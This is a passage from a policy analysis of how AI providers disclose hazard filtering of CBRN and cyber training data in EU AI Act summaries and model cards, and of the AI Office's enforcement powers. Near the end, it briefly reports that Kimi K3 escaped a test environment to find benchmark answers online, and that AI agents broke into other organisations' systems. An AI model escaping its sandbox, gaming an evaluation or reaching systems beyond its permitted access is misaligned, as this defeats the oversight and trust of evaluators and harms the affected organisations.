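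This holds only for broad subjects. The phrase "hazardous biology" reveals very little, but a list of the mutations or production steps that experts consider most critical would show readers which ones matter. A public statement should therefore name only broad categories, such as biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber weapons.

The risk of disclosure starts to outweigh the public benefit somewhere between a general description of the filtering technique and the exact keywords or classifier. The case for keeping the removed items secret is strong. O'Brien and colleagues withheld only the removed documents, but a company with a far more capable model could reasonably keep its keywords and classifier private as well.

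The public template contains no express security exception, but a provider hardly needs one, because no field requires keywords, classifiers or lists of removed hazardous documents. The AI Office may sometimes need these details to judge whether a filter works. A leak from its files could do as much damage as publication, so it would be sensible for the Office to request percentages, test results and a few samples before a full list. The "strictly necessary" rule in Article 78 also supports this approach.

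## What do the published summaries say about filtering?

By early December 2026, providers had published at least 80 summaries. Eight of these, from seven providers, date from July to September 2026 and cover models from most of the largest AI companies. In these eight, no provider reports removing CBRN or cyber-weapons material from its training data. In five, the provider mentions filtering for "safety", which may or may not cover such material.

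### Counting the summaries

Maynard points out that nobody keeps an official register of summaries or audits the answers. The AI Accountability Lab's website *GPAI Training Transparency*, maintained by researchers at Trinity College Dublin, has the most complete count.

In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues, who developed the site's grading method, found only four summaries and a Microsoft document with a similar structure. None of the four came from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. By 7 August, five days after the Commission's enforcement powers began, the AI Accountability Lab had found 39 summaries and thought another 20 were missing. By early December, it had found 80 and listed 46 as missing.

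Both figures are estimates. The 80 include summaries for Phi-1 and Phi-2, Microsoft models from 2023 that do not need one until August 2027. The list of missing summaries depends partly on how the lab treats families of models. For example, it includes Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, although Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) names that model and covers the whole Gemini 3 Pro family. Kimi K3, a Chinese model that the lab described in August as comparable to large US models, is on neither list.

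The lab could not find a summary for GPT-OSS, the open-weight model for which OpenAI reused its CBRN filters from GPT-4o. Of the missing summaries, this one would have been especially useful because it would have shown how a provider describes a publicly known hazard filter on the EU form.

### What the grades measure

The AI Accountability Lab grades each summary on up to 242 questions, such as whether the provider gives its name and whether the links work. An evaluator scores each answer as sufficient (1), partly sufficient (0.5) or insufficient (0). According to the lab's *Methodology*, it then gives each score a weight from 1 to 25, based on the importance of the information.

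The results produce two grades. The transparency grade measures whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct. The usefulness grade measures whether people can find the information and understand it well enough to act on it. An A+ requires at least 95%, a C requires 50%, and anything below 25% is an F.

The lab designed the grades around people's ability to enforce their rights, especially over copyright and personal data. Only 17 of the 242 questions concern section 3 of the template, where a provider would be most likely to describe a filter, and those 17 also cover copyright opt-outs. The lab counts the optional fields, so a provider can lose marks for leaving section 3.3 empty, but could presumably earn them by describing any relevant kind of data processing.

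AI Accountability Lab's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) shows that a summary's grade reveals little about hazard filtering. It gives Anthropic's summary 56% for transparency (a C) and 49% for usefulness (a D+). The transparency score is 36% for public datasets but 90% for data processing. In the data processing section of its *Public Summary of Training Content Claude Opus 5* (2026), Anthropic explains how its crawler treats opt-outs, gives one sentence on illegal content, and writes "Not applicable" in the optional field.

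When Blankvoort and colleagues tested the method in January, the summary for Apertus, an open model from Switzerland, scored highest of the five documents, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. SmolLM3, an open model from Hugging Face, scored 83% and 86%. Microsoft's document for Phi-4 scored lowest, with 33% and 25%, because it was sparse and left out whole parts of the template. The researchers also found that the template's free-text boxes led providers to answer in very different forms, which made the summaries harder to compare.

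The gap between open projects and large companies has lasted. By early December, the lab had graded 64 summaries and given 15 a B or better for transparency. Most of the 15 came from European or open projects, although NVIDIA received a B for its Nemotron 3 and 3.5 models. The flagship models of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Mistral received C+ or C, and DeepSeek-V4 received D+. For usefulness, 27 of the 64 summaries received D+ or worse.

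These grades don't measure how safe a model is. A developer that trained on thousands of papers about dangerous pathogens could earn an A by listing and linking every source, while one that filtered those papers out could earn a D because it described its sources vaguely.

### Websites and datasets

The lab found in August that no provider had named the websites it crawled, and two prominent later filings don't name them either. Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), dated 12 August, describes the company's top 10% of domains by type, such as news outlets and scientific publishers, and by country code, such as .jp and .fr. Microsoft seems to have compiled the list that the template requires, since it says that many of the top domains are based in China or Japan, but it does not publish the names.

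OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), dated 2 September, lists only categories, including patent repositories, government resources and "region-specific portals".

None of the other six summaries names the crawled websites either. Anthropic mentions technical documentation and maths sites, along with top-level domains such as .com and .org. Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers its Muse Spark model, only refers readers to a general page about its crawlers. Mistral gives no list for one of its small models, according to AI Accountability Lab's *Ministral 3 3B*.

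Without the lists, outsiders cannot even tell whether a large virology site is missing.

Providers say slightly more about public datasets. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft name Common Crawl, and Microsoft also names Wikipedia and public code from GitHub. None of the three says which Common Crawl snapshots it used. In August, the AI Accountability Lab found the same omission in most summaries. Google and Meta do not name any large public dataset.

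OpenAI is specific only about copyright when it explains how it selected parts of large public datasets. It says it consults a US government list of piracy sites when deciding which websites to exclude from public web data. It gives no comparable detail about weapons. It mentions "safety filtering" only in the box for smaller datasets, and does not say what that filtering removes.

The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) shows that a much fuller answer is possible. In it, the developers of Apertus 1.5 name and link each large dataset and explain that they filtered the text further for website opt-outs, toxicity and quality. Readers can follow the links to see how the compilers of each dataset had already filtered it. The institute's answer on crawling is much weaker, since it ticks "yes" and gives no further details.

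There is another gap in the summaries for models built on older models. According to Mistral AI's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), the 3-billion-parameter version of Ministral 3 depends on Mistral Small 3.1, which the company released in March 2025. Mistral has until August 2027 to publish a summary for that older model. If Mistral filtered that model's pretraining data for hazards, the Ministral summary could leave this out.

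### Illegal content

All eight summaries have an answer in section 3.2, on removing illegal content, but none of the answers mentions terrorist content, which the Commission names in its instructions. So even where the template covers instructions for making weapons, the answers do not show whether the providers removed any.

Most of the answers are very general. Microsoft writes only that it "follows applicable laws and best practices to avoid or remove illegal content", without describing any measure. Meta says it takes "proactive measures" and that it cleaned, filtered, summarised and rated its data. Anthropic lists "active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking".

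OpenAI names more specific tools: keyword rules, classifiers and hash-matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known illegal material. But it says its measures "may include" these tools. The AI Accountability Lab criticised this kind of wording in August because it leaves people unsure whether a company took an action.

xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) states more definitely that the company's measures "include" filtering, keyword rules and classifiers. The AI Accountability Lab wrote in August that the summary's section on illegal content did not mention child sexual abuse material "or any relevant measures". The version dated 8 July does not mention such material, but it lists general measures.

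The Swiss National AI Institute describes its filter in the most detail. It says that it removed "toxic documents" with a classifier, names the language model it built the classifier on, and links to the training examples. In machine learning, "toxic" usually means abusive or hateful, not poisonous, so this description gives no reason to think that the classifier looked for chemical weapons. The description does show that a provider can explain a filter's method in a few sentences. A provider could describe a hazard filter at similar length without publishing its training examples.

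### What "safety" filtering might mean

OpenAI describes its text as "curated and filtered for quality and safety", and uses similar wording for images, audio and video. It discusses illegal content separately, which suggests that "safety" covers more than illegality. But filtering for safety could mean removing pornography, abuse, instructions for self-harm, weapons-relevant papers or some combination. OpenAI also lists "safety" as a purpose of its synthetic data, where the word refers to examples added to the training data.

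xAI uses exactly the same phrase about its own text. Other parts of the two summaries also match. Both companies say that they worked with third parties to access data "spanning a diverse set of domains and contexts", and they describe the languages in their data in the same words. One company may have adapted the other's text, or both may have used a common source. Either way, the shared phrase is poor evidence that their filters remove the same material.

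Google says its "safety filtering" may remove "irrelevant or harmful content", including pornographic and violent material and material that breaks laws on child sexual abuse. Much pornography is lawful, so Google goes beyond what section 3.2 asks. A bomb-making manual might count as violent, but a paper on how bird flu spreads between mammals would not. Google's list of examples is not exhaustive, so the filter could still cover such papers.

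Google seems to have taken this description from its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, which says that Google's process "involves, on a case-by-case basis" filtering the same kinds of content. The EU summary says that the process "may" involve this, which is less definite than what Google had already published. The summary also covers a whole family of models, including Gemini 3.5 Flash, so a reader cannot tell whether Google changed its filtering for the later ones.

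For MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft says it used "safety classifiers" to remove "sensitive data", but it does not define "sensitive". Microsoft's *MAI Image 2 Data Summary*, for an image-generation model, contains almost the same sentence, so this may be standard wording that the company uses for different kinds of model and different hazards. Microsoft also excludes crawled content that violates its Responsible AI policies. This could include material on weapons, but the summary does not explain what those policies prohibit.

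### Microsoft's cyber model

Among the eight filings, only the one for MAI-Cyber-1-Flash mentions cybersecurity material, and it describes that material as added to the training data. Microsoft built the model to find and repair flaws in software. Its *Data Summary for MAI-Cyber-1-Flash* (2026) says that the company trained the model on tasks such as scanning for vulnerabilities, writing patches and "proof-of-concept generation", which means writing code to show that an attacker could exploit a flaw.

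Some of this knowledge would help attackers as well as defenders, so its inclusion is important for a reader to know about the model. The template leads providers to disclose it because section 1.3 covers the content they included.

Microsoft also added its own heading, "Rationale or purpose of data selection". It could have explained a hazard filter there, but it explains only which data it chose to improve the model's coding and cybersecurity skills. Microsoft replaced the optional text box in section 3.3 with two yes-or-no questions. One is whether the dataset was "cleaned or modified before model training", and Microsoft answers yes.

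Microsoft says that the model's public datasets and crawled sources were "safety-filtered". The model card, *MAI-Cyber-1-Flash* (2026), says that the company also trained the model "to forget" content that could support the development of weapons. The EU summary does not mention this safeguard, which was applied during training and is different from a data filter.

The extra step suggests that the safety filtering had not removed everything relevant to weapons, or at least that Microsoft did not want to rely on that filtering. Microsoft may have added the step purely as a precaution, but it is still a good reason not to assume that "safety-filtered" data is free of weapons-relevant material.

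### Comparing the eight summaries

| Provider and model | Illegal content (section 3.2) | "Safety" filtering | Weapons, CBRN or cyber material | Optional field (section 3.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | Filtering, scoring, moderation and blocking | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | "Not applicable" |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Tools that the measures "may include" | Yes, undefined | Not mentioned | "N/A" |
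| Google, Gemini 3 Pro family | Names child sexual abuse material | Yes, with pornographic and violent content as examples | Not mentioned | Blank |
| Meta, Muse Spark | "Proactive measures" | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | "N/A" |
| xAI, Grok 4.5 | Filtering, keyword rules and classifiers | Yes, undefined | Not mentioned | Blank |
| Microsoft, MAI-Thinking-1 | Laws and best practices | Yes, for undefined "sensitive data" | Not mentioned | Yes-or-no answers |
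| Microsoft, MAI-Cyber-1-Flash | Laws and best practices | Yes, undefined | Cybersecurity tasks added | Yes-or-no answers |
| Swiss National AI Institute, Apertus 1.5 | Classifier for toxic text | Toxicity only | Not mentioned | Measures against memorising text |

Readers cannot conclude from the table that OpenAI filters for safety and Anthropic does not, because the template did not clearly require either company to mention a filter for lawful hazardous material. Anthropic's researchers published an experiment with a hazard filter in 2025. The company could have used a similar filter on Claude Opus 5 and still truthfully completed the form in the same words.

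"Safety" is most likely to include weapons-relevant data in OpenAI's case, because the company has described CBRN filters for earlier models in other documents. But OpenAI could have used the same phrase if it had dropped those filters for GPT-6 Astra and kept only one for pornography. Readers also can't tell from the phrase how strict a filter is.

The eight summaries are only a tenth of those the AI Accountability Lab has found, and seven come from large US companies, so another provider may have named weapons-relevant data in section 3.3. However, the table shows that several of the companies with the most capable models have published summaries that do not name such data in that section.

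Apertus is easier to check than the other models. The Swiss National AI Institute has published the code it used to prepare the text for the first version, and says that it filtered the text for version 1.5 in a very similar way. It is also releasing the datasets. A researcher who wanted to know whether the institute had removed virology papers could read the code and search the data instead of relying on the form.

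## Where else do developers disclose hazard filtering?

Developers describe hazard filters most clearly in documents they publish voluntarily when they release a model, such as model cards, system cards and launch posts. OpenAI has disclosed a CBRN filter this way, and the Chinese company Moonshot AI has disclosed removing hacking material. Both disclosures concern open-weight models, and researchers tracking the EU filings have not found a summary for either model. The voluntary documents for OpenAI's and Anthropic's closed models can be almost as vague as the EU summaries.

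### OpenAI's open-weight models

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) covers two text models that anyone can download. In it, OpenAI says that it reused GPT-4o's CBRN filters. That statement doesn't mention cyber weapons or give a threshold or the share of documents removed.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, reports that the company also "downsampled" several biology datasets by a factor of about two, so the models trained on roughly half as much of that data. Downsampling is cruder than filtering because it removes harmless documents along with hazardous ones. A company making laboratory software would want to know about it, since it could weaken a model's general biology as well as its knowledge of pathogens. But without the names or sizes of the datasets, readers can't work out how much biology data OpenAI removed.

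OpenAI also tested what an attacker could do with the larger model by training one copy to be as dangerous as possible in biology and chemistry, and another in hacking. Neither reached OpenAI's threshold for "High" capability. This is useful evidence about the model's risk, but it doesn't show how much the filter contributed, because OpenAI compared the copies with that threshold and with other open models, not with a version trained on unfiltered data.

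OpenAI published the models on 5 August 2025, three days after the EU duties began, so the extra two years allowed for older models do not apply. The summary that the AI Accountability Lab could not find is therefore already due.

The summary is probably the only one of the three EU documents that OpenAI would owe for these models. OpenAI released them under Apache 2.0, a permissive open-source licence, and published their weights and architecture. The larger model took 2.1 million hours of computing on Nvidia's H100 chips. At a theoretical peak of about 10¹⁵ operations per second, that comes to:

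2.1 million × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 7.6 × 10²⁴ operations

Real training runs achieve well under the peak, so the model almost certainly falls below the 10²⁵ threshold for systemic risk. Unless the Commission classified it as a systemic-risk model for other reasons, the open-source exemption would apply, and the AI Office would learn about the CBRN filter from the public model card.

### OpenAI's hosted models

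GPT-5.5, which OpenAI runs on its own servers, has both a system card and an EU summary. In the system card, OpenAI says that it uses safety classifiers "to help prevent or reduce the use of harmful or sensitive content" in training, and gives sexual material involving minors as its example. This description could cover a CBRN filter, but it would also fit a filter that removed nothing about weapons.

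OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is less definite, and the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) marked it down for stating what the measures against illegal content "may" include. Someone who read only the summary would miss OpenAI's plain statement elsewhere that it uses safety classifiers. That statement also covers "harmful or sensitive" material, a broader category than "illegal" content. Neither passage confirms that OpenAI applied the GPT-4o filters, or any later version of them, to GPT-5.5.

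OpenAI was more specific about which subjects it filtered for an open-weight model than it is in this passage about a more capable hosted model.

### Anthropic's research and its products

Anthropic has published much more about filtering as a research method than about filtering in its products. Chen and colleagues reported how they filtered CBRN material in a 2025 experiment and what effect it had. But they trained the models just for this experiment, so the results do not show that Anthropic filtered any Claude model the same way.

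Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 has one sentence on the subject, in which Anthropic says it used several cleaning and filtering methods, "including deduplication and classification". Classification could mean sorting text by language or quality, or identifying text about nerve agents.

The same card devotes about 16 pages to testing the models' CBRN capabilities. Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached the level at which its policy requires stronger protections against CBRN misuse, and it applied those protections as a precaution. For someone worried about misuse, this is more useful than a statement that Anthropic had filtered the data, because it shows that whatever filtering Anthropic did left enough capability to justify further safeguards. But a laboratory cannot learn from the tests which literature the model never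 saw.

Anthropic also publishes a policy explaining how it trains its models. A passage headed "Gathering and filtering training material" discusses where the material comes from and the personal data it may contain, but does not describe a filter. The policy is mainly about privacy, so this omission is weak evidence about Anthropic's safety practices.

The system card and the EU filings are hard to compare directly because they cover different models. Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025, so its summary is not due until August 2027. The AI Accountability Lab lists six later Claude models, from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.6, as missing summaries, but it has found summaries for newer models, including Opus 5. Someone who read only the Opus 5 summary would not learn that Anthropic had built and tested a CBRN filter.

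### What a transparency score measures

The December 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index has three indicators on data processing. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, the index's entry for the company, gives Anthropic zero on all three.

The first indicator requires a developer to disclose all the methods it uses to turn acquired data into training data. Anthropic lost this point partly because the word "including" left it unclear whether the list in its system card was complete. The second indicator requires the main purpose of each method, and the third requires an explanation of how the developer carries out each method, for example with a particular type of classifier.

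These indicators do not measure whether a company discloses hazard filtering. OpenAI's sentence about its CBRN filters would not earn the first point on its own, because it describes only one step of the process. A company that did no hazard filtering could earn all three points by explaining how it removes duplicates, spam and web formatting. The number of high-scoring companies is therefore a poor estimate of how many disclose hazard filtering.

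The second indicator comes closest to covering what the public template leaves out. A developer that had to give a purpose for every processing method would find it hard to omit a separate classifier for weapons-relevant data. However, it might still describe its hazard filter vaguely, as a toxicity filter, because the examples of acceptable purposes include removing "toxic data" and low-quality data but do not mention weapons.

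Anthropic told Stanford CRFM that it withheld the purposes and techniques because the information was proprietary, and that it kept it private to protect its competitive advantages and intellectual property. It gave the same reason for not disclosing its largest public datasets and the size of its training data. The index's first 18 indicators all concern training data, and Anthropic earned three of them.

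### Moonshot's removal of hacking material

Unlike OpenAI, Moonshot disclosed a measurement of what its data removal achieved. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related data while developing Kimi K3.1 Pro, a very large open-weight model released in October. The removal covered both the training text and the tasks used for reinforcement learning, a stage in which the model attempts problems and is rewarded for success. Moonshot kept general coding tasks.

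*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot noticed the model getting better at exploiting software flaws as the company increased its later-stage training, although it had not set out to train a hacking model. Moonshot traced the improvement to security content mixed into the general data for mid-training, a stage between pretraining and the final tuning, and to a set of security tasks in the reinforcement learning.

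To measure the effect, Moonshot tested its models on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. For each flaw, the model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choice. A version trained without the removal succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks, compared with 81.0% for the released version. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the previous model, Kimi K3, succeeded on 33.3%.

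Without the removal, the new model would have scored 57.2 percentage points higher than K3. The removal reduced that lead by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. This doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model can still exploit most of the flaws in the test.

The removal moved K3.1 Pro from above to below a rival open model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7% on the same test according to Moonshot. This fits Moonshot's stated aim of not releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", although the company argued that the best closed models were still ahead.

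The timing of the removal may partly explain its limited effect. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of K3, which had already learned from its own pretraining data. General coding ability, which Moonshot deliberately kept, probably also helps a model write exploits.

Moonshot thus disclosed that it had removed material, what the material was about and the stages at which it did so. None of the three accounts of the launch reports how much data it removed or how it identified that data. The accounts also differ on the subject: AsiaOne refers to "cyber-related data", Constantin to material related to cyberattacks, and Maier to "security-related data". A filter for all security data would remove textbooks on network defence that a filter for attack code might leave in place. A firm building a tool to find and repair software flaws would need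 to know which kind of data Moonshot removed.

There is no sign of an EU summary for K3.1 Pro. As of early December, Moonshot was not on any of the AI Accountability Lab's lists, including its list of missing summaries. In July, Maynard looked for a summary for the earlier Kimi K2.5 and could not find one either (*What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*). Maynard notes that this does not prove a breach, because the duty applies only if Moonshot placed the model on the EU market. Among Moonshot's Chinese competitors, the lab had found a summary only from MiniMax in August, but by December it had also graded summaries from ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent.

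A summary for K3.1 Pro might not have mentioned the removal anyway. Most writing about software security is lawful, so Moonshot could have answered the question on illegal content without mentioning the removal. Someone who read only that summary would not learn about the removal or the test results.

### Open research projects

*Deep Ignorance* provides the most complete disclosure, although its models probably need no EU summary. Outsiders can check the paper's claims by examining the published filter and testing the filtered and unfiltered models side by side. If a company published only a percentage, readers would have to take that figure on trust.

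If a project starts from a public dataset and publishes its filter, other people can work out much of what the filter removed. Withholding the removed documents, as O'Brien and colleagues did, then makes them less convenient to obtain but does not keep them secret.

Apertus shows that an open project can do much of this for a model that has an EU summary, but the filter its developers describe targets toxic text, not weapons-relevant data.

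The table compares the voluntary disclosures with the EU filings.

| Model | What the developer disclosed by choice | EU summary | What a reader of the EU summary alone would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, gpt-oss | A CBRN filter, and some biology datasets cut by about half | None found | No summary to read |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Safety classifiers for "harmful or sensitive" content | Yes | A definite statement that OpenAI uses safety classifiers |
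| Anthropic, Claude | Deduplication and classification for Opus 4; a CBRN filter in separate research | Yes, for newer models such as Opus 5 | That Anthropic has tested a CBRN filter |
| Moonshot, Kimi K3.1 Pro | Removal of cyber data at two stages, with test scores | None found | No summary to read |
| EleutherAI, research models | The filter's design, code and removal rates | Probably not required | No summary to read |
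| Swiss National AI Institute, Apertus | Data-preparation code and datasets | Yes | The means to check what the filters removed |

### Why the documents differ

Anthropic has said that it keeps its data processing private for competitive reasons. That explains why companies withhold details, but not why a company would name a filter in one public document and omit it from another, since competitors can read both. The companies have not given reasons for the difference, so the explanations that follow are interpretation.

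One likely reason is that safety claims earn trust when a company most needs it. The two clearest commercial disclosures both accompanied open-weight releases. OpenAI acknowledges in the gpt-oss card that it cannot withdraw the models or add safeguards after people download them. A data filter is one of the few protections that stay with the weights, so a company releasing an open model has a strong reason to mention it. A company that hosts its model can point to monitoring and blocked accounts instead.

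Moonshot had further reasons to reassure people. Constantin reports that K3 drew scrutiny in August after escaping a test environment to find a benchmark's answers online. A week before the K3.1 Pro launch, according to AsiaOne, China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware. The proposal probably came too late to influence the training, but it gave Moonshot a good reason to publicise what it had removed.

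Companies have less to gain from candour in legal filings, and the risk is more obvious. A regulator can check a definite statement in an EU summary against the company's internal records, so lawyers may prefer "may include" to "we used". The difference in risk is only one of degree, because a company can also face legal action over a misleading safety claim in a model card. Hedged wording can also have a more innocent cause. In the GPT-6 Astra summary, OpenAI says that its disclosures about the types and quantities of training data also apply to later releases of the model. A company might reasonably avoid firm statements about its filters when describing versions it has not yet trained.

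The documents also have different readers. OpenAI lists its EU summaries on a help page about complying with the AI Act and publishes its system cards on a separate safety site. If different teams write them, nobody may have checked whether the two accounts of filtering match. Despite this separation, the AI Accountability Lab complained in August that some providers were using their EU summaries for marketing.

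The simplest explanation is that the EU template has no question about hazard filters. Anthropic's disclosures about its public datasets support this. The company told Stanford CRFM that the names of its largest public datasets were proprietary, but it named Common Crawl in its EU summary for Claude Opus 5, where the template requires providers to name large public datasets.

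## Can the AI Office act on a silent summary, and what change would require an answer?

The AI Office can ask a provider whether it filtered its training data for hazards, but it cannot treat a public summary as defective just because it omits a filter. Since August 2026 the Office has contacted providers that published no summary, and there is no sign that it has asked anyone about hazard filtering. To make providers disclose filters publicly, the European Commission would have to add a question to the template, which it could do without changing the Act.

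### From a request to a fine

The Act gives the enforcement powers over general-purpose models to the Commission, which mostly acts through the AI Office.

Under Article 91, the Commission can request the documentation a provider has to keep and any other information it needs to check compliance. The request must set a deadline. Euractiv reports that if the provider doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request, and ignoring that one can lead to a fine.

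Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model if the documents were not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk. The Office can appoint independent experts and ask for access to the model, including source code. But testing the model alone would be a poor way to find a hazard filter. If a model answers virology questions badly, a filter may have removed the relevant papers from its training data, or the developer may never have collected many of them.

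Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The obvious measure for a defective summary is to request that the provider correct it.

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, gives incorrect or misleading answers to a formal request, refuses access to a model, or ignores a measure the Commission has requested. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. A firm with a turnover of €2 million would still have a ceiling of €15 million, but the Commission must keep the fine proportionate. It must also hear the provider first, and the provider can challenge the fine in the EU courts.

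The European Commission says that the AI Office may verify whether a provider has filled in the summary template correctly, but will not check work by work whether the provider used specific content. If a virologist complained that a particular paper was missing from a model's training data, the AI Office would not check whether the provider had used it.

### Three summaries and a false claim

Releasing a general-purpose model in the EU in 2026 without publishing a summary would be the clearest breach, because Article 53(1)(d) applies to every provider, including open-source ones. The provider could argue only that the duty does not apply to this model or that another summary already covers it.

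OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models show how the second argument might work. In August, the AI Accountability Lab found a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol, and suggested that OpenAI might not need a separate one if it had built Sol from Luna. However, the European Commission allows one summary to cover several models only if their summaries would be identical and the document names each model. The lab still listed Sol's summary as missing in December.

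A second provider publishes a summary but writes in section 3.2 only that it follows applicable laws and best practices, as Microsoft did for MAI-Thinking-1. This also looks like a breach, though a less serious one. The field requires a general description of the measures taken, and the provider hasn't described any.

The template calls such measures "advisable" and protects the details of the provider's business practices. A provider could cite this to defend taking no measures and saying so, or describing its measures briefly, but not to defend an answer from which nobody can tell what it did. Article 53(1)(d) itself requires the summary to be "sufficiently detailed", so the AI Office would have a legal basis for requesting a better answer even if the provider argued that the requirement to be accurate and comprehensive comes from the Commission's notice, which cannot add duties to the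 Act. In that better answer, the provider might name a classifier for terrorist content and still disclose nothing about lawful weapons-relevant data.

A third provider completes every required field. It lists its crawled domains and describes how it removes terrorist manuals, but doesn't mention a separate filter that removed thousands of lawful papers on CBRN subjects. This does not look like a breach, because section 3.2 does not cover lawful papers and section 3.3 is optional. The AI Office's best argument would be that the provider used only part of a large public dataset and failed to explain how it selected that part. Even if that argument succeeded, the provider might only have to add a few words about "safety classifiers".

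The AI Office could still ask about the filter under Article 91. If the model is open-source and exempt from the documentation duties, the Office could ask how the provider selected parts of a public dataset, since it needs that information to check the summary. The provider would have to answer truthfully. But the Commission can use Article 93 only to make a provider meet its existing duties, so the Commission could not order the provider to publish the answer in a field that the template leaves optional.

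A false claim differs from silence because the AI Office could probably treat it as a breach. Suppose a provider writes in section 3.3 that it removed CBRN material from its training data, when it ran no such filter. The provider might argue that an error in an optional field cannot breach a duty that did not require the field. That argument is weak because the Commission expects all the information in a summary to be accurate. The claim also misdescribes the content used for training, which is the subject of Article 53(1)(d), since the data still contains the material.

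Exaggeration would be harder to prove. A provider that ran a short keyword list could truthfully say that it "filtered for biological hazards" even if the list missed most of them. A claim to have removed *all* such material would be easier to disprove. The Commission could fine a provider just for making a false claim in reply to a formal request. A false claim made only in a model card would fall outside the summary duty, although consumer protection law might apply.

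These rules give a cautious provider a reason to leave the optional field blank, because omitting a real filter carries no risk under the summary duty, while describing it carelessly could lead to a fine.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Several large companies were late to publish summaries. OpenAI, Google and xAI still had not published any in March 2026, according to the Tech Policy Press article *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate*. On 7 August, five days after the enforcement powers began, Euractiv ran an article headlined "AI labs at odds with EU over half-hearted data disclosures". The article included comments from the AI Office and providers, according to the AI Accountability Lab, whose work it featured.

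The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, describes the office's approach until then as very cooperative. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the training-data form or had not answered informal questions about copyright, but she did not name them. Hazard filtering was not among the safety subjects she described, though it could have come up in the answers.

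Since then, public attention has moved to AI agents that broke into other organisations' systems. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that "the AI Act is fully enforced" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A month later, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over such incidents. That investigation is separate from the work on summaries.

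In early December, the AI Accountability Lab said that the AI Office was investigating compliance with the duty to publish training-data summaries. The Commission does not appear to have announced any fine or formal order over a summary. This is unsurprising after four months, because a provider that receives a request has time to answer, correct its summary and contest any findings.

The AI Office also has limited staff. Its evaluation unit had 36 people just before enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Not all of them would work on summaries, and escaped agents are a more urgent problem than a vague description of data cleaning.

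The AI Office has opened a public complaint tool, a channel for downstream providers and a confidential tool for whistleblowers to report problems (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). A company making laboratory software could use the downstream channel if its supplier refused to explain a gap in a model's knowledge of pathogens. The whistleblower tool might be the best way to expose a false claim of filtering, because an employee can see whether the filter ran and an outsider usually can't. None of these tools makes it a breach to leave a lawful filter out of the summary.

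### Ways to change the rule

The quickest way to require disclosure is to revise the template. Article 53(1)(d) requires a summary "according to a template provided by the AI Office", so changing the template changes what providers must publish. The European Commission has said it will monitor the template and revise it where necessary, and that it could do so even before enforcement began. It does not appear to have issued a revised version. Officials have changed the template before, replacing the draft's field on "unwanted" content with a narrower one on illegal content.

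Lawmakers could instead amend the Act, which would give a new question a firmer legal basis but take much longer. The 2026 amendment did not change Article 53. Its main changes are listed as later dates for high-risk systems and new bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual content without the consent of the people shown.

The political pressure for more disclosure comes mostly from concerns about copyright. Euronews' *EU Parliament votes for ‘permanent’ fix for AI copyright* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the European Parliament called for a lasting solution to the AI copyright issue. California lawmakers have considered AB 412, a bill that would make developers identify the copyrighted works they trained on. Techdirt's *California’s AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026) objects that this information often does not exist and that developers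 cannot realistically obtain it.

A full list of works could reveal a hazard filter by accident. If a provider had to list every document it used from a public dataset, anyone could compare that list with the original dataset and find the documents the provider had removed. These would include duplicates and spam as well as hazardous papers, so the reader would still have to guess why each one was missing. Someone seeking weapons information might find the result more useful than a researcher who only wanted to know which subjects the filter covered. Exposing the removed documents carries the greatest security risk, and the list would still not state the subjects, which could be disclosed with very little risk.

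Other proposals focus on the AI Office's own access. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside leading AI companies, according to *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026). Such a team could learn a lot about a filter, but the public might not hear what it learned. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy of the choices behind companies' safety claims, which would make those choices visible without telling companies how to make them. Similarly, a question about hazard filters could make companies' filtering choices visible without obliging them to filter.

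### What California asks

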